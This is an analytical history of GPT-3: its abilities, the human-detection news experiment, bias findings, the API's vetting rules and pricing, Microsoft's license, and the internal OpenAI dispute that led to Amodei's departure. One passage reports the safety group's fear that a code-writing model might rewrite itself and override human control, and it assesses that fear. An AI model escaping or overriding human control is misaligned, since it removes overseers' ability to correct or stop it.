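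Some abilities appeared abruptly. The loss fell smoothly from one model to the next, but the second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, solved only about half of the two-digit addition and subtraction problems, while GPT-3 solved 100 percent of the additions and 98.9 percent of the subtractions. GPT-3 also solved 80 percent of three-digit additions and about a quarter of four-digit ones. The team searched the training data for the three-digit problems and found fewer than 1 percent of them, so GPT-3 had probably not memorized the answers. A developer could therefore forecast the next model's loss quite accurately and still be surprised by its abilities, which matters for any argument about release.

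The model was remarkable by the standards of 2020, but erratic. It scored 65 percent on a set of 374 analogy questions from an American college entrance exam, compared with 57 percent for the average applicant. Yet it did little better than chance at judging whether one sentence implied another, it could not reverse the letters of a word, and it had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. In longer texts it repeated or contradicted itself. Brown and colleagues thought that predicting text might eventually reach its limits, and that other techniques, such as learning from human feedback, would probably have to supplement it.

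### Could people recognize its news articles?

OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 partly for fear of machine-written fake news, so Brown and colleagues tested whether people could recognize news articles written by GPT-3. They gave each of their models three real news articles as examples, then had it write an article of about 200 words for each of 25 headlines and subtitles from newser.com. They did not hand-pick the best results. For each model, about 80 people in the United States took a quiz that paired each headline with either the human article or the machine's. They rated each article on a five-point scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

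To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers also ran the quiz with a deliberately bad model. In that version, people identified the author correctly 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

| Model that wrote the machine articles | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Deliberately bad model | 86% |
| 125 million parameters | 76% |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 62% |
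| 13 billion parameters | 55% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 52% |

The margin of error for GPT-3 ran from 49 to 54 percent, so the participants may have been doing no better than guessing. In a second experiment with longer articles, which used 12 Reuters stories and machine versions of about 500 words, accuracy was again 52 percent for GPT-3, against 88 percent for the bad model. Only 12 percent of answers were right for the most deceptive article, which was about a split in the United Methodist Church.

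The experiment was well designed to test whether a short article looks as if a person wrote it, but it did not measure whether readers believed the articles or changed their minds because of them. Participants saw each text without a publisher's name and were not asked to check its facts, although factual errors were one of the few reliable signs of a machine author. Brown and colleagues mentioned earlier research suggesting that software might detect such text better than people could. Still, the result strengthened the case for the caution over GPT-2, because most people could no longer tell machine-written articles from human ones by reading them.

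### Misuse and bias in the GPT-3 paper

Jack Clark, the policy director, led the paper's analysis of GPT-3's effects on society. It covered deliberate misuse, bias and energy consumption, but did not discuss the fear Amodei's team had in 2019 that the model might approach AGI.

Brown and colleagues wrote that a good language model could help with any harmful activity that depends on producing text. They listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and the false stories that fraudsters use to win a victim's trust. A shortage of people who can write well enough limits many of these activities. They called the result of the news experiment "a concerning milestone".

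"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners," the paper that introduced GPT-3, estimated that the immediate danger of misuse was low. OpenAI had continued the forum monitoring it began with GPT-2, and since the spring of 2019 it had found fewer people experimenting with language models and no successful attacks. It also consulted professional threat analysts about skilled groups, such as those working for governments. The analysts had seen no change in operations that might benefit from language models, and thought the models might not be worth a large investment while they remained so hard to control.

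Much of this argument depended on reliability. Brown and colleagues gave the example of a disinformation bot whose posts make sense 99 percent of the time. Its owner still needs a person to catch the other 1 percent, which limits how many posts it can produce. They expected researchers to build models consistent and steerable enough to interest attackers, but did not say when.

The monitoring covered only people with access to GPT-2 and similar models, and no outsider had yet used GPT-3. It could show that weaker models had caused little trouble, but whether a much better model would attract more interest was a matter of judgment. Supporters of release could cite more than a year without successful attacks, though opponents could answer with the news experiment in the same paper.

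The evidence on bias was more direct, because the team could test GPT-3 itself. They concluded broadly that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases". They gave GPT-3 openings such as "The detective was a" and compared the probabilities of male and female words coming next. Male words were more likely for 83 percent of the 388 occupations tested, and the bias grew stronger when the prompt described the worker as competent. GPT-3 described women by their appearance more often than men, and it used words such as "violent" and "terrorism" more often about Islam than about other religions. When the researchers compared racial categories in seven models, words associated with "Black" had the most negative tone in five of them. They cautioned that they had deliberately prompted the models to write about race, and that their word counts would also include negative words that came from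 the subject being discussed, such as slavery.

A company could cause this kind of harm without bad intentions, for instance by using GPT-3 to sort job applications, so vetting customers for honesty would not prevent it.

### The API and its rules

OpenAI executives Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder announced the company's API on 11 June 2020, although the group around Amodei had led the research on GPT-3. Vanian (2020), in *Buzzy research lab OpenAI debuts first product*, reported it for Fortune as the laboratory's first commercial product. The GPT-3 paper mentions Brockman only in the acknowledgments, among several people thanked for helping to run evaluations.

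OpenAI (2020) called the API a "text in, text out" interface that customers could try on almost any task in English. It ran models from the GPT-3 family. Customers could steer these models with examples in the prompt, as in the paper, or have them trained further on a larger set of examples. Most commercial AI systems of the time did one job, but the same API could serve a search engine, a tutoring site and a game. This versatility was its main attraction, but it also made misuse harder to foresee, because OpenAI did not know everything that people would make with the API.

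For this reason OpenAI began with a private beta, open only to users it had approved. Early users included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet, Reddit and researchers at the Middlebury Institute, who had earlier tested GPT-2 for extremist propaganda. VentureBeat also listed Casetext, which made software for lawyers, and Replika, a companion chatbot. The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) said the free beta would last two months, but OpenAI did not start charging until October.

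The rules became stricter over the summer. The version of the announcement on OpenAI's website today dates from 18 September, but *OpenAI API* (2020), a blog's copy from 31 July, preserves earlier wording. In July, OpenAI said it had vetted each beta user and would cut off anyone whose use caused physical or mental harm, including harassment, intentional deception, radicalization, spam and astroturfing (faking a grassroots campaign). It expected to refine these categories with experience.

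By September the announcement also described a mandatory review of every application before its public release. The review covered whether OpenAI supported that kind of use, how risky and open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer planned to deal with misuse. OpenAI may have asked some of these questions before it published them. It also added emotional harm and insufficient safeguards against misuse by an application's users to its grounds for cutting customers off.

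The question about open-endedness addressed a danger that OpenAI's researchers had warned about in 2019, that public tools would let anyone produce synthetic text at scale. An application that gave users unlimited text from any prompt would have been such a tool, even if its developer was honest. OpenAI preferred applications with limits, such as a restricted topic, a maximum length, an output filter or a person who checked each text before it went out.

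Developers could experiment without approval only on a very small scale. According to Packt's *Going live*, part of a later handbook for developers, OpenAI treated an application as live once more than five people used its output, including the developer's own colleagues. Anyone who passed that limit without approval could lose access immediately and without warning, perhaps permanently.

OpenAI also admitted a small number of academics to study misuse and bias. It had tens of thousands of applicants for this program and gave priority to research on fairness and representation.

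These controls were much tighter than anything OpenAI could have enforced on a published model, but OpenAI set them and could relax them. It eventually dropped the waiting list, and according to the change log in its *Usage policies*, from October 2022 developers who followed the rules no longer had to wait for approval.

### What it cost

At the start of September 2020, OpenAI sent beta users its first prices, which Gwern Branwen, an independent writer and researcher, posted on Reddit. OpenAI confirmed in a statement published by Tech Monitor (2020) that there would be four pricing plans from 1 October, which The Next Web described in detail. The company said that the API would stay in a limited private beta and that it had no schedule for opening it to everyone.

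| Plan | Price | Tokens included | Each extra 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | Free for up to three months | 100,000 in total | Not offered |
| Create | $100 a month | 2 million a month | 8 cents |
| Build | $400 a month | 10 million a month | 6 cents |
| Scale | By agreement with OpenAI | By agreement | By agreement |

Two million tokens came to about 3,000 pages of text. But Synced's *Is OpenAI’s GPT-3 API Beta Pricing Too Rich for Researchers?* (2020) pointed out that customers paid for the tokens in their prompts as well as those they got back. This made few-shot learning expensive, because the customer had to send the examples again with every request. A request with 1,500 tokens of examples and a 100-token answer cost 8 cents under the Create plan, so the monthly $100 would have paid for 1,250 such requests.

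Murat Ayfer, who ran a free website that used GPT-3 to write short philosophical essays, told Tech Monitor that its output so far would have cost about $6,000, or close to $18,000 including the prompts he used in the background. He expected developers would have to pass the cost on, so only applications people really wanted would survive. Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thought OpenAI seemed willing to make deals but worried that the prices pressured start-ups to find income or capital early and favored established companies.

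The charges were far above the cost of electricity. Generating 100 pages cost more than $3 under the Create plan, while Brown and colleagues had estimated that it used a few cents' worth of energy. OpenAI also had to pay for hardware, staff and the training of the model, so it may not have made a large profit. Jay Alammar, an investor and machine learning instructor, wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's lead allowed it to charge what it liked until competitors arrived. Prices later fell. OpenAI's *davinci-002*, a replacement for the original GPT-3 models, costs $2 per million tokens, compared with $50 under the Create plan.

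### OpenAI's case for selling access

OpenAI gave three reasons for offering an API instead of publishing the model. The first was that revenue would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. This was a change from the summer of 2019, when Microsoft invested and OpenAI wrote that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its costs, "but that would mean changing our focus". It intended to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. TechTalks quoted this passage after the API's launch as evidence that OpenAI was becoming, at least in part, a product company. OpenAI now argued that the API had sharpened its focus, because customers' needs pushed it toward general-purpose technology that people could use.

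OpenAI's second reason was that GPT-3 was so large that only big companies could have run it, even if OpenAI had given it away. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 350 gigabytes, many times the memory of any single graphics processor sold in 2020. The API let small businesses use GPT-3 without owning the machines, although the prices limited how much they could use it. It did not let researchers examine the inside of the model.

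The third reason was control. OpenAI said that it could respond to misuse more easily through an API, because it could adjust or withdraw access, whereas it could not recall a published model. It wrote that since the uses of its models were hard to predict, it felt "inherently safer" to start small and broaden access over time. The argument follows from GPT-2, whose staged release had only delayed the point at which anyone could use the model as they liked. But OpenAI could act only on misuse it noticed, and a single customer's harmless-looking prompts might be part of some larger misuse.

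All three are reasons to prefer the API to publication, and on control the API was clearly the more cautious choice. They do not show that selling access was better than keeping GPT-3 inside the laboratory, or than giving access only to researchers, as OpenAI had first done with the larger versions of GPT-2. OpenAI defended selling access separately in the same announcement, saying that commercial products were one way to make sure it had enough money to succeed in its mission, and that working with customers would teach it how to deploy powerful systems safely, which it expected to be hard.

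The second of these arguments had some force. GPT-3 was weak enough that mistakes with it were unlikely to be catastrophic, and OpenAI could not learn everything about real customers in a laboratory. But it could have learned most of this from a free trial with a few dozen partners. The argument from money depended on an actual business whose income would grow as more people used the API, which gave OpenAI a reason to admit more customers and ease the reviews that slowed them down. Someone could therefore accept every safeguard OpenAI had announced and still worry about what the company would do once it depended on the income.

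### Microsoft's license

On 22 September 2020, four days after OpenAI updated its rules, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, announced that the company was "teaming up with OpenAI to exclusively license GPT-3" (Microsoft, 2020). The same day, OpenAI (2020) said it had agreed to license GPT-3 to Microsoft "for their own products and services". OpenAI did not use the word "exclusive" in its announcement, and it assured existing and future API customers that nothing would change for them. By then OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications to use the API.

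The license gave Microsoft exclusive access to the model itself, but other companies could still use GPT-3. According to a Microsoft spokesperson cited in Statt's article for The Verge, *Microsoft exclusively licenses OpenAI’s groundbreaking GPT-3 text generation model*, the company would have unique access to the underlying code. API customers could send prompts to OpenAI's servers and build applications around the answers, while Microsoft could study how GPT-3 worked and build the technology into its own software.

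Microsoft later used GPT-3 in Power Apps, where people without programming experience could describe a formula in ordinary words and the software would write it. *New Azure OpenAI Service combines access to powerful GPT-3 language models* describes how Microsoft also began selling access to GPT-3 to its business customers. After that, OpenAI was no longer the only company deciding who could use the model.

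In 2019, OpenAI had preferred licensing technology to Microsoft over building a product, so the agreement was closer to its original plan than the API was. But the agreement fit less well with OpenAI's third argument for the API, that GPT-3 was safer on its own servers, where it could monitor how customers used the model and cut off their access. When OpenAI announced the license, it gave no price or duration and did not say whether Microsoft would have to follow the rules it had set for everyone else.

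## The argument inside OpenAI over releasing GPT-3

Some of the people who had built GPT-3 objected to selling it. Karen Hao, who had profiled OpenAI in 2020, reports their objections in her book *Empire of AI* (2025). An article she adapted from the book for The Atlantic drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*. Kevin Roose's 2026 article in The Atlantic adds two incidents from the API's private beta. Both writers relied on people recalling the argument several years later, when GPT-3 looked like the start of an industry. OpenAI's papers and announcements from 2020 are a useful check on these memories, but the company wrote them for the public and they don't mention any disagreement.

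### The safety group and the API's builders

Hao describes "clans" within OpenAI, including the Safety clan around Dario Amodei. In the book's chapter *Gods and Demons*, she says that many in that clan were early followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where effort and money will do the most good and counts runaway AI among the gravest dangers.

Greg Brockman, Mira Murati and Peter Welinder represented the API publicly. The Amodeis had earlier kept Brockman out of the language project. Turning GPT-3 into a product gave him a large role in language models that did not depend on their consent, which probably made it harder to discuss the API calmly.

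Sam Altman had come to OpenAI full time in March 2019 from Y Combinator, a company that funds and advises start-ups. According to SuperSummary's *Empire of AI*, a study guide to Hao's book, he believed that start-ups had to outperform their competitors aggressively, and he pushed OpenAI to grow its models quickly. Amodei and others in the safety group felt that the company was not checking carefully enough whether the new models could do harm. But Altman also supported some restrictions. He worried about corporate espionage and restricted access to the company's data, and at one point he argued for limiting both publications and releases because the models were becoming dangerous.

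The safety group's most distinctive fear about the API concerned GPT-3's skill at writing computer code. SuperSummary reports that the group thought a program able to write effective code might rewrite its own and override human control. Taken literally, this was far-fetched. The API sent back text, which did nothing unless a customer chose to run it, and GPT-3's parameters did not change when people typed prompts. To improve itself, GPT-3, which could not reverse the letters of a word, would have had to write better training software than OpenAI's engineers, and someone would have had to run that software on thousands of chips.

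The worry makes more sense if it was about where the research was heading. If models kept improving with size, a later one might write much of the code for its successor, and a company that routinely sold each model as soon as it worked would have little time to notice the change. A study guide condenses heavily, so it may have reduced an argument like this to a fear about GPT-3 itself.

OpenAI went ahead with the release in June. Afterward the safety group kept asking for tighter controls and was "largely overruled", according to the guide. But the rules became stricter over the summer, and by September OpenAI was reviewing every application before it was released to the public. The group's pressure may have contributed, or the company may have learned from its first customers.

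People also objected to how Altman reached the decision. Hao reports that several of them, including Dario Amodei, took their concerns about Altman to individual board members. They said he had made both the Microsoft deal and the deployment of GPT-3 a foregone conclusion, while leading dissenters to believe they had a real say until it was too late to change course. OpenAI's published rules did not require a board vote before a release, so dissenters could only try to persuade Altman or approach the directors privately.

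The timing gives this complaint some support. OpenAI announced the API within weeks of describing GPT-3, and it already had a working product and early users such as Algolia and Quizlet. Building the software and finding partners must have taken longer than that, so the company had put a good deal of work into a launch before the public knew GPT-3 existed. But companies often build a product before they decide to release it, and a chief executive who hears objections and then overrules them has not necessarily deceived anyone. The charge depends on what Altman told the dissenters and what he had already promised to others when he said it, and the main witnesses on both points are the people who lost the argument.

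### Building quickly and releasing slowly

Amodei had wanted to build a very large GPT-3 soon. In Hao's account, GPT-2 convinced him that enlarging language models was perhaps the fastest path to AGI, though probably not enough by itself. OpenAI had just warned the public about GPT-2's dangers, and a larger model could make them worse. Amodei proposed that OpenAI enlarge its language model as fast as possible but not release it immediately, and Altman agreed.

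Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 Nvidia V100s, then the most powerful chips for this kind of training. Amodei proposed using all of them at once, when researchers considered a few dozen chips a large training run. Many of his colleagues doubted it would work, and some argued that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable. GPT-3's sudden skill at arithmetic later lent some support to that argument, since a single jump in size had produced an ability that nobody had forecast.

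The argument for moving quickly relied on the claim in Amodei's 2017 essay, *Big Blob of Compute*, that intelligence depends mostly on scale. If he was right, anyone with enough chips could build a powerful system, and OpenAI could not prevent this by holding back. It could only build one early and use the time before others caught up to learn how to make such systems safe. A developer with a year's lead can stop to study what it has built without falling behind, whereas one with no lead has to choose between safety research and keeping up.

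Amodei also thought safety researchers needed strong models to work on. In 2017 he, Paul Christiano and others had published a way to train AI on human preferences. People watched pairs of short clips of a simulated figure and chose the better one. A program learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used its predictions to reward the figure for movements people would probably like, until it could do a backflip. Amodei wanted to apply the method to human values, which required a system that could talk. "We want a language model that humans can give feedback on and interact with," he told Hao in 2019. The original GPT was too limited for this, so he worked with Alec Radford to build larger models.

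Christiano has since described another argument common in OpenAI's early days, about a "hardware overhang", meaning computing power that AI developers have not yet put to use. The argument was that if researchers held back for several years while chips improved and multiplied, whoever finally built a capable system could scale it up enormously within months, giving everyone else little warning. Progress would come in smaller steps if developers built as large as the hardware allowed at every stage. Christiano thought in hindsight that the effect was real. He guessed that it mattered more than all the additional work the AI safety community would have done if AI had advanced more slowly.

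Critics reply that a laboratory speeds up its rivals by racing ahead. To illustrate with hypothetical dates, if OpenAI builds a system in 2020 that its rivals would otherwise finish in 2025, it has five years to work on safety. But if news of its success makes the rivals start at once and finish in 2022, it has two years, and several companies have the technology three years sooner.

OpenAI's researchers spread that news themselves by publishing the scaling laws in January 2020 and the GPT-3 paper in May. A laboratory that wanted the longest possible lead would have kept both secret. Amodei had pressed for reviews of "information hazards", so he knew that knowledge could be dangerous, and that caution is hard to reconcile with publishing the scaling laws.

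Hao also disputes the idea that somebody else would soon have done the same. She concludes that even in Silicon Valley, other companies and investors did not put vast sums into scaling until OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022. A Chinese AI researcher told her that no team in China could have raised $1 billion for a technology without explaining exactly what it would look like and what it would be good for. If Hao is right, OpenAI did much to create the competition it was trying to stay ahead of.

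A defender can answer that the main ideas were already public. Google had invented the transformer, the type of network the GPT models use, and more than five groups had reproduced GPT-2 within six months. Hao's evidence also comes from a world in which OpenAI existed, so we can't infer from it what Google would have done by 2025 without a rival to react to. These are good reasons to think large language models would have come eventually. But the case for hurrying holds only if they were coming soon, because there is no point in rushing to build a lead over competitors who are ten years away.

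Hao describes Amodei's position as accelerating the development of AI while throttling its adoption, so it was consistent for him to build GPT-3 and then urge delay. But he needed to control both development and adoption to carry out this plan, and he controlled only development. His allies had backed the big model for their own reasons. Ilya Sutskever wanted to test his belief that a large enough network would become intelligent, Brockman wanted to raise the company's profile, and Altman wanted to make the most ambitious attempt possible. Hao told Brodsky in *Cracking the 'Empire of AI'* that Altman saw scaling as the quickest way to dominance.

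The plan also needed an investor's money. Before Microsoft invested in 2019, its co-founder Bill Gates was the only holdout among those considering the deal. Video games and robot hands did not impress him, and he wanted an AI that could digest books and answer questions about them. In April, a few researchers flew to Seattle to show him an improved GPT-2. According to Hao, the demonstration swayed him just enough for the deal to go through. Language models had helped bring in the money for GPT-3 because they looked useful, and Microsoft was unlikely to keep paying for larger and larger models that stayed in the laboratory.

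### The case for launching and the case for waiting

People have added to the arguments on both sides since 2020, often knowing what happened next. The table gives the earliest good evidence for each main premise.

| Premise | Supports | Earliest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sales will pay for research | Launching | OpenAI's API announcement, 2020 |
| Real customers will teach OpenAI how to release models safely | Launching | OpenAI's API announcement, 2020 |
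| The immediate danger of misuse is low | Launching | GPT-3 paper, 2020 |
| Competitors will soon have similar models anyway | Launching | GPT-2 replications, 2019; as an argument about GPT-3, later accounts |
| Steady progress is safer than a sudden jump | Launching | Later statements by Christiano and Altman, though Christiano dates the idea to OpenAI's early days |
| Customers could misuse the model on a large scale | Waiting | OpenAI's report on GPT-2, 2019, and the GPT-3 paper |
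| Models that write code could escape human control | Waiting | Hao's book, 2025 |
| Publicity will set off a race | Waiting | OpenAI's charter, 2018, for races in general; later accounts for GPT-3 |
| Commercial commitments are hard to undo | Waiting | OpenAI's statement on Microsoft, 2019, and an Amodei email of 2019 that Roose reported in 2026 |

The revenue argument was strong in general but weak as a reason to launch in June. OpenAI needed money, since it could not afford to train GPT-3 again after finding a bug. But the beta was free until October, so a delay of a few months would have cost the company almost no income. It would have deprived OpenAI of some evidence of demand, which a company hoping to raise more money would want to show investors. By September, tens of thousands of people had applied to use the API.

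Learning from customers was a better reason to start early. Jack Clark had defended the staged release of GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models, and GPT-3 offered more realistic practice. But this trial would be most useful if OpenAI was prepared to close the API after a bad enough result. If the company had come to depend on the income by then, customers' experience could improve the rules but was unlikely to reverse the decision to release GPT-3.

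Whether to wait also depended on how far ahead OpenAI was. If competitors were a few months behind, they would soon offer something similar, perhaps with fewer safeguards, and OpenAI would have gained little by waiting while giving up influence over how people used the technology. If they were years behind, OpenAI could wait without losing much influence. Amodei's strategy assumed that a lead was possible and worth a great deal of money. After building one with GPT-3, he could reasonably ask why the company would not use it. Hao reports that researchers at Google, which had invented the transformer, were shocked that OpenAI had beaten them with it. This suggests the lead was real, though nobody at OpenAI could have been sure of its length in June 2020.

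The public record on misuse is awkward for the safety group. Clark led the analysis in the GPT-3 paper that rated the immediate danger as low, and a reader would not have guessed that some of the paper's authors wanted to hold the model back. They could fairly answer that low danger today was no reason to hurry, especially since their own experiment had found that people could barely tell GPT-3's news articles from human ones. But delay reduces misuse only if someone uses the time well, for example to build better detectors or train the model to refuse harmful requests. A request to wait is much more persuasive if it comes with a list of such tasks and a date or test result that would end the delay. Without these, Altman might reasonably have suspected that the group would never be satisfied.

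People in AI safety use the term "acceleration risk", which *Gods and Demons* defines as the risk of intensifying competition between companies or countries and so speeding up AI to a dangerous degree. GPT-3 could do this through both its paper, which showed experts that scaling worked, and its API, which showed executives and investors that customers wanted the result. Holding back the API would have withheld only the commercial evidence. That may still have been worth doing, because researchers at other companies needed their executives' approval to spend tens of millions of dollars on chips. But the safety group had helped write the paper, so it shared responsibility for whatever the paper set off. Its members also share responsibility for the effects of their later decision to found a competitor. According to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), the boom in generative AI might not have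 come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

The strongest argument for waiting was that OpenAI could end a delay whenever it liked but could not easily take back a launch. It could cut off a single customer at any time, but closing the whole API would mean breaking the businesses that customers had built on it, giving up the income and finding other work for the staff who ran it. In 2019, OpenAI had already worried that building a product would change its focus. The same year, according to iFeng, Amodei warned colleagues in an email that the company's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could later override it. Waiting would also mean losing months of experience with real customers, which OpenAI could not recover, but that loss was smaller and easier to estimate.

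When the evidence is this uncertain, much depends on who has to prove their case. OpenAI had held back GPT-2 because harm seemed possible, but it gave approved customers access to GPT-3 and promised to act on the harm it found. Its December statement announcing Amodei's departure described the API as a way to "safely access" its models (OpenAI, 2020). Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, thought the company later went further in this direction. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused OpenAI of "rewriting history" about GPT-2's cautious launch in the company's new post on safety. He thought the post tipped the company toward releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Nobody could have produced such evidence in June 2020, when few people outside OpenAI had used GPT-3.

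### The customer list and Kanye West

The two incidents Roose describes happened after OpenAI had decided to offer the API, and they concern who got access to it. During the private beta, Amodei asked Altman for a list of the approved customers, and Altman sent one. According to Long's summary, Amodei later said he had found a second, longer list that Altman had never mentioned. iFeng adds that Amodei had asked for the list because he was worried about misuse, and that he suspected the leadership of bypassing the normal review to speed up sales.

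The two lists may have differed for innocent reasons. OpenAI was adding customers during the beta, so a list could be out of date within days, and different teams might have counted research partners or free trials differently. The dates on the lists, and the names that appeared on only one of them, would show whether either explanation holds. Without those details, the story rests on the account of Amodei, who already distrusted Altman.

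If Altman knowingly sent Amodei an incomplete customer list, the incident was mainly about honesty, and Amodei could have been right to object even if he approved of every customer on the full list. If the omitted customers had skipped the vetting, the incident was also about how GPT-3 was released. OpenAI's main safety argument for the API was that it knew who was using GPT-3 and could cut them off. That argument fails if the people responsible for safety don't have an accurate list of users.

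The other incident involved the rapper Kanye West, whom Altman met in 2020. Altman proposed that West join the GPT-3 beta, and Clark, the policy director, blocked this. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reports instead that Altman promised West early access. Clark objected partly to West's erratic behavior. In mid-September, West had posted a video that appeared to show him urinating on a Grammy award. If the order of events is right, the API had been running for about three months by then, and OpenAI had just tightened its rules.

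This was a small disagreement about release. None of the accounts accuses Altman of hiding anything from Clark. A famous and unpredictable user could have embarrassed OpenAI or published something offensive that GPT-3 had written, but he was no more likely than other customers to cause a catastrophe. The more serious concern is that the chief executive could offer access to someone he had met while other applicants went through a review. But the review worked. Clark said no to his own boss and prevailed, which suggests that the safety group had some influence over the API.

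### "Because safety"

Colleagues outside the safety group resented Amodei's habit of using the word "safety" to end arguments because, according to iFeng, he tied his own opinion to safety and morality, so anyone who opposed him sounded as if they cared about neither. His group also used terms that, according to Long, nontechnical staff could not follow, so outsiders found it hard to challenge the reasoning behind its demands.

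Reasoning common among effective altruists helps explain how this could happen without bad faith. They often compare actions by expected value, the size of an effect multiplied by its probability. By this method, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people counts as much as 8,000 certain deaths. No sales forecast could outweigh that, and no experiment on GPT-3 could show that the true chance was a thousand times smaller. A colleague who wanted to launch could therefore lose the argument without hearing a claim he could test.

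The same method can also favor a launch. If income from the API made it slightly more likely that a careful laboratory would reach AGI first, that too would have an enormous expected value. OpenAI made partly this argument when it publicly explained the API, saying that commercial success would help it achieve its mission. Both sides could appeal to the safety of humanity, but neither could measure the probabilities its argument depended on.

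Amodei may still have been right about the API. Some of his group's concerns were specific enough for others to check, such as who the customers were and whether the rules would hold up under commercial pressure. But his manner made it harder for colleagues to tell these concerns from the speculative ones, and by the later part of 2020 neither side trusted the other's motives. According to iFeng, the leadership suspected him of using safety to gain power over decisions, while he believed they would drop any safeguard that got in the way of business. When he later asked for a veto over new products and the leadership was reluctant to grant it, both sides took this as confirmation of their suspicions.

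## The negotiations and the departure, late 2020

The idea of founding a separate company was about a year old when Amodei asked for a veto. In 2019, while he was considering a move to DeepMind, Jared Kaplan, the physics professor who led OpenAI's research on scaling laws, suggested that he start a company instead. According to Long's summary of Kevin Roose's reporting in The Atlantic, Kaplan asked why Amodei didn't gather everyone who prioritized safety and found a company with them. In iFeng's version, Kaplan said that if Amodei was going to worry wherever he went, he might as well found his own laboratory.

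Amodei was already thinking of leaving in 2019, before OpenAI had an API, so the sale of GPT-3 did not give him the idea. If he had moved to DeepMind alone, OpenAI would have lost one executive. But Kaplan's suggestion meant he might leave with a team that knew how to train large models, which would take away much of OpenAI's research leadership and create a competitor.

### BATNA

According to Long, Amodei had found his six co-founders by 2020. Hagey and Jin describe the group as forming toward the end of that year, when the pandemic had moved OpenAI's meetings to video calls. The seven talked on Slack, the messaging service OpenAI used, in a secret channel they named "BATNA".

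The name is a business-school abbreviation for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", meaning the best option a person has if talks fail. For Amodei's group, that was a new company. In the channel they discussed which researchers to bring, where to raise money, how many graphics processors they needed and what to call the company, according to iFeng. As they settled these questions, they had less to lose by leaving, and Altman would have to offer more to keep them.

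It's hard to tell whether they still hoped to stay. The name suggests that they did, since people who have ruled out an agreement don't need an alternative to it. Long writes that Amodei expected Altman to refuse his demand for a veto over releases, but hoped the demand would push Altman toward a compromise. But iFeng reports that the group was planning the company before the final confrontation, so they may have mostly decided to leave while they were still bargaining with Altman.

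### What Amodei asked for

Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay. Hagey and Jin report that Amodei said he would accept nothing less than reporting directly to the board, and that he could not work with Greg Brockman. Roose reports a longer list of conditions. Long and iFeng describe one of them, that the safety team would have the power to stop the release of any new product.

Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist in late 2020, gave another version under oath in October 2025, when lawyers questioned him for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. Some of the questions, posted by a user of the forum LessWrong as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, concerned a 52-page memo he had written in 2023 to persuade OpenAI's independent directors to remove Altman. In a section on how Altman set colleagues against each other, Sutskever wrote that Altman took no firm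 position on Amodei's wish "to run all of research at OpenAI" and have Brockman fired. He testified that he had blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting these conditions. Asked whether the conditions were fair, Sutskever said he didn't know them precisely enough, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

Sutskever testified under oath, while the journalists' sources for the conditions are mostly anonymous. But he gave no date for the conditions, so he may have been describing an earlier quarrel. He had also taken much of the memo from Mira Murati without checking it, and he told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

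Sutskever also had a personal interest in the matter. He and Amodei jointly set OpenAI's research direction, so he would have lost his share of that role if Amodei had run all research. According to Reuters' *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year*, he testified in May 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reported that in November 2023, after the board fired Altman, Sutskever opposed a proposed merger with Anthropic that might have put Amodei in charge of OpenAI. Still, he wrote the memo to accuse Altman, not Amodei, and would have had little reason to invent a demand by Amodei for that purpose.

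The demand about Brockman appears in both Sutskever's account and Hagey and Jin's, but Sutskever's version is stronger. The milder version, "I can't work with him," could have been met by keeping the two men apart. Altman had done something similar earlier, when he kept Brockman off the language project. By late 2020 this was much harder, because Brockman was helping to lead the API, which ran on GPT-3. To separate them, Altman would have had to take Brockman off the company's only commercial product or take Amodei off language models. In practice, the milder demand may have been close to the one Sutskever remembered.

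Since his promotion in 2019, Amodei had reported to Altman, who could overrule, reassign or dismiss him. If he had reported to the board instead, only the directors would have had that power. OpenAI would have had two executives of roughly equal standing, and the board would have had to settle their disputes.

That board was not neutral, since as of March 2019 Brockman was its chairman and Amodei's brother-in-law, Holden Karnofsky, was a director. Amodei said he couldn't work with Brockman, but he would have been reporting to a board Brockman chaired unless Brockman gave up his seat.

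### The release veto

The veto is the condition most closely connected with the argument over GPT-3. It concerned deployment, because the safety team could have used it to stop or delay a model that the rest of the company wanted to sell, and it equally concerned governance, because it settled who would decide without specifying what they should decide. If Amodei had asked OpenAI to wait six months before its next release, or until the model passed a certain test, he would have been requesting a particular deployment decision. With a veto, he could have approved every product OpenAI proposed and still have gained power, since executives would have needed his team's consent each time.

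The veto would also have been limited, since the safety team could have used it to stop a product but not to launch one, spend the company's money or change its research plans. It would have mattered most for OpenAI's future products. If the condition covered only new products, as in both summaries, the existing API would have stayed open. The team would also have had no say over Microsoft, which already had its own license to GPT-3.

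The veto's strength would have depended on who could fire Amodei. If he reported to Altman and blocked a release, Altman could have replaced him with someone more agreeable. Altman could not have done this if Amodei reported to the board. The veto and the reporting line would therefore have made each other more valuable, although Hagey and Jin report one of these conditions and Roose the other. Together they would have given Amodei a secure power to stop OpenAI's products, which no other executive had.

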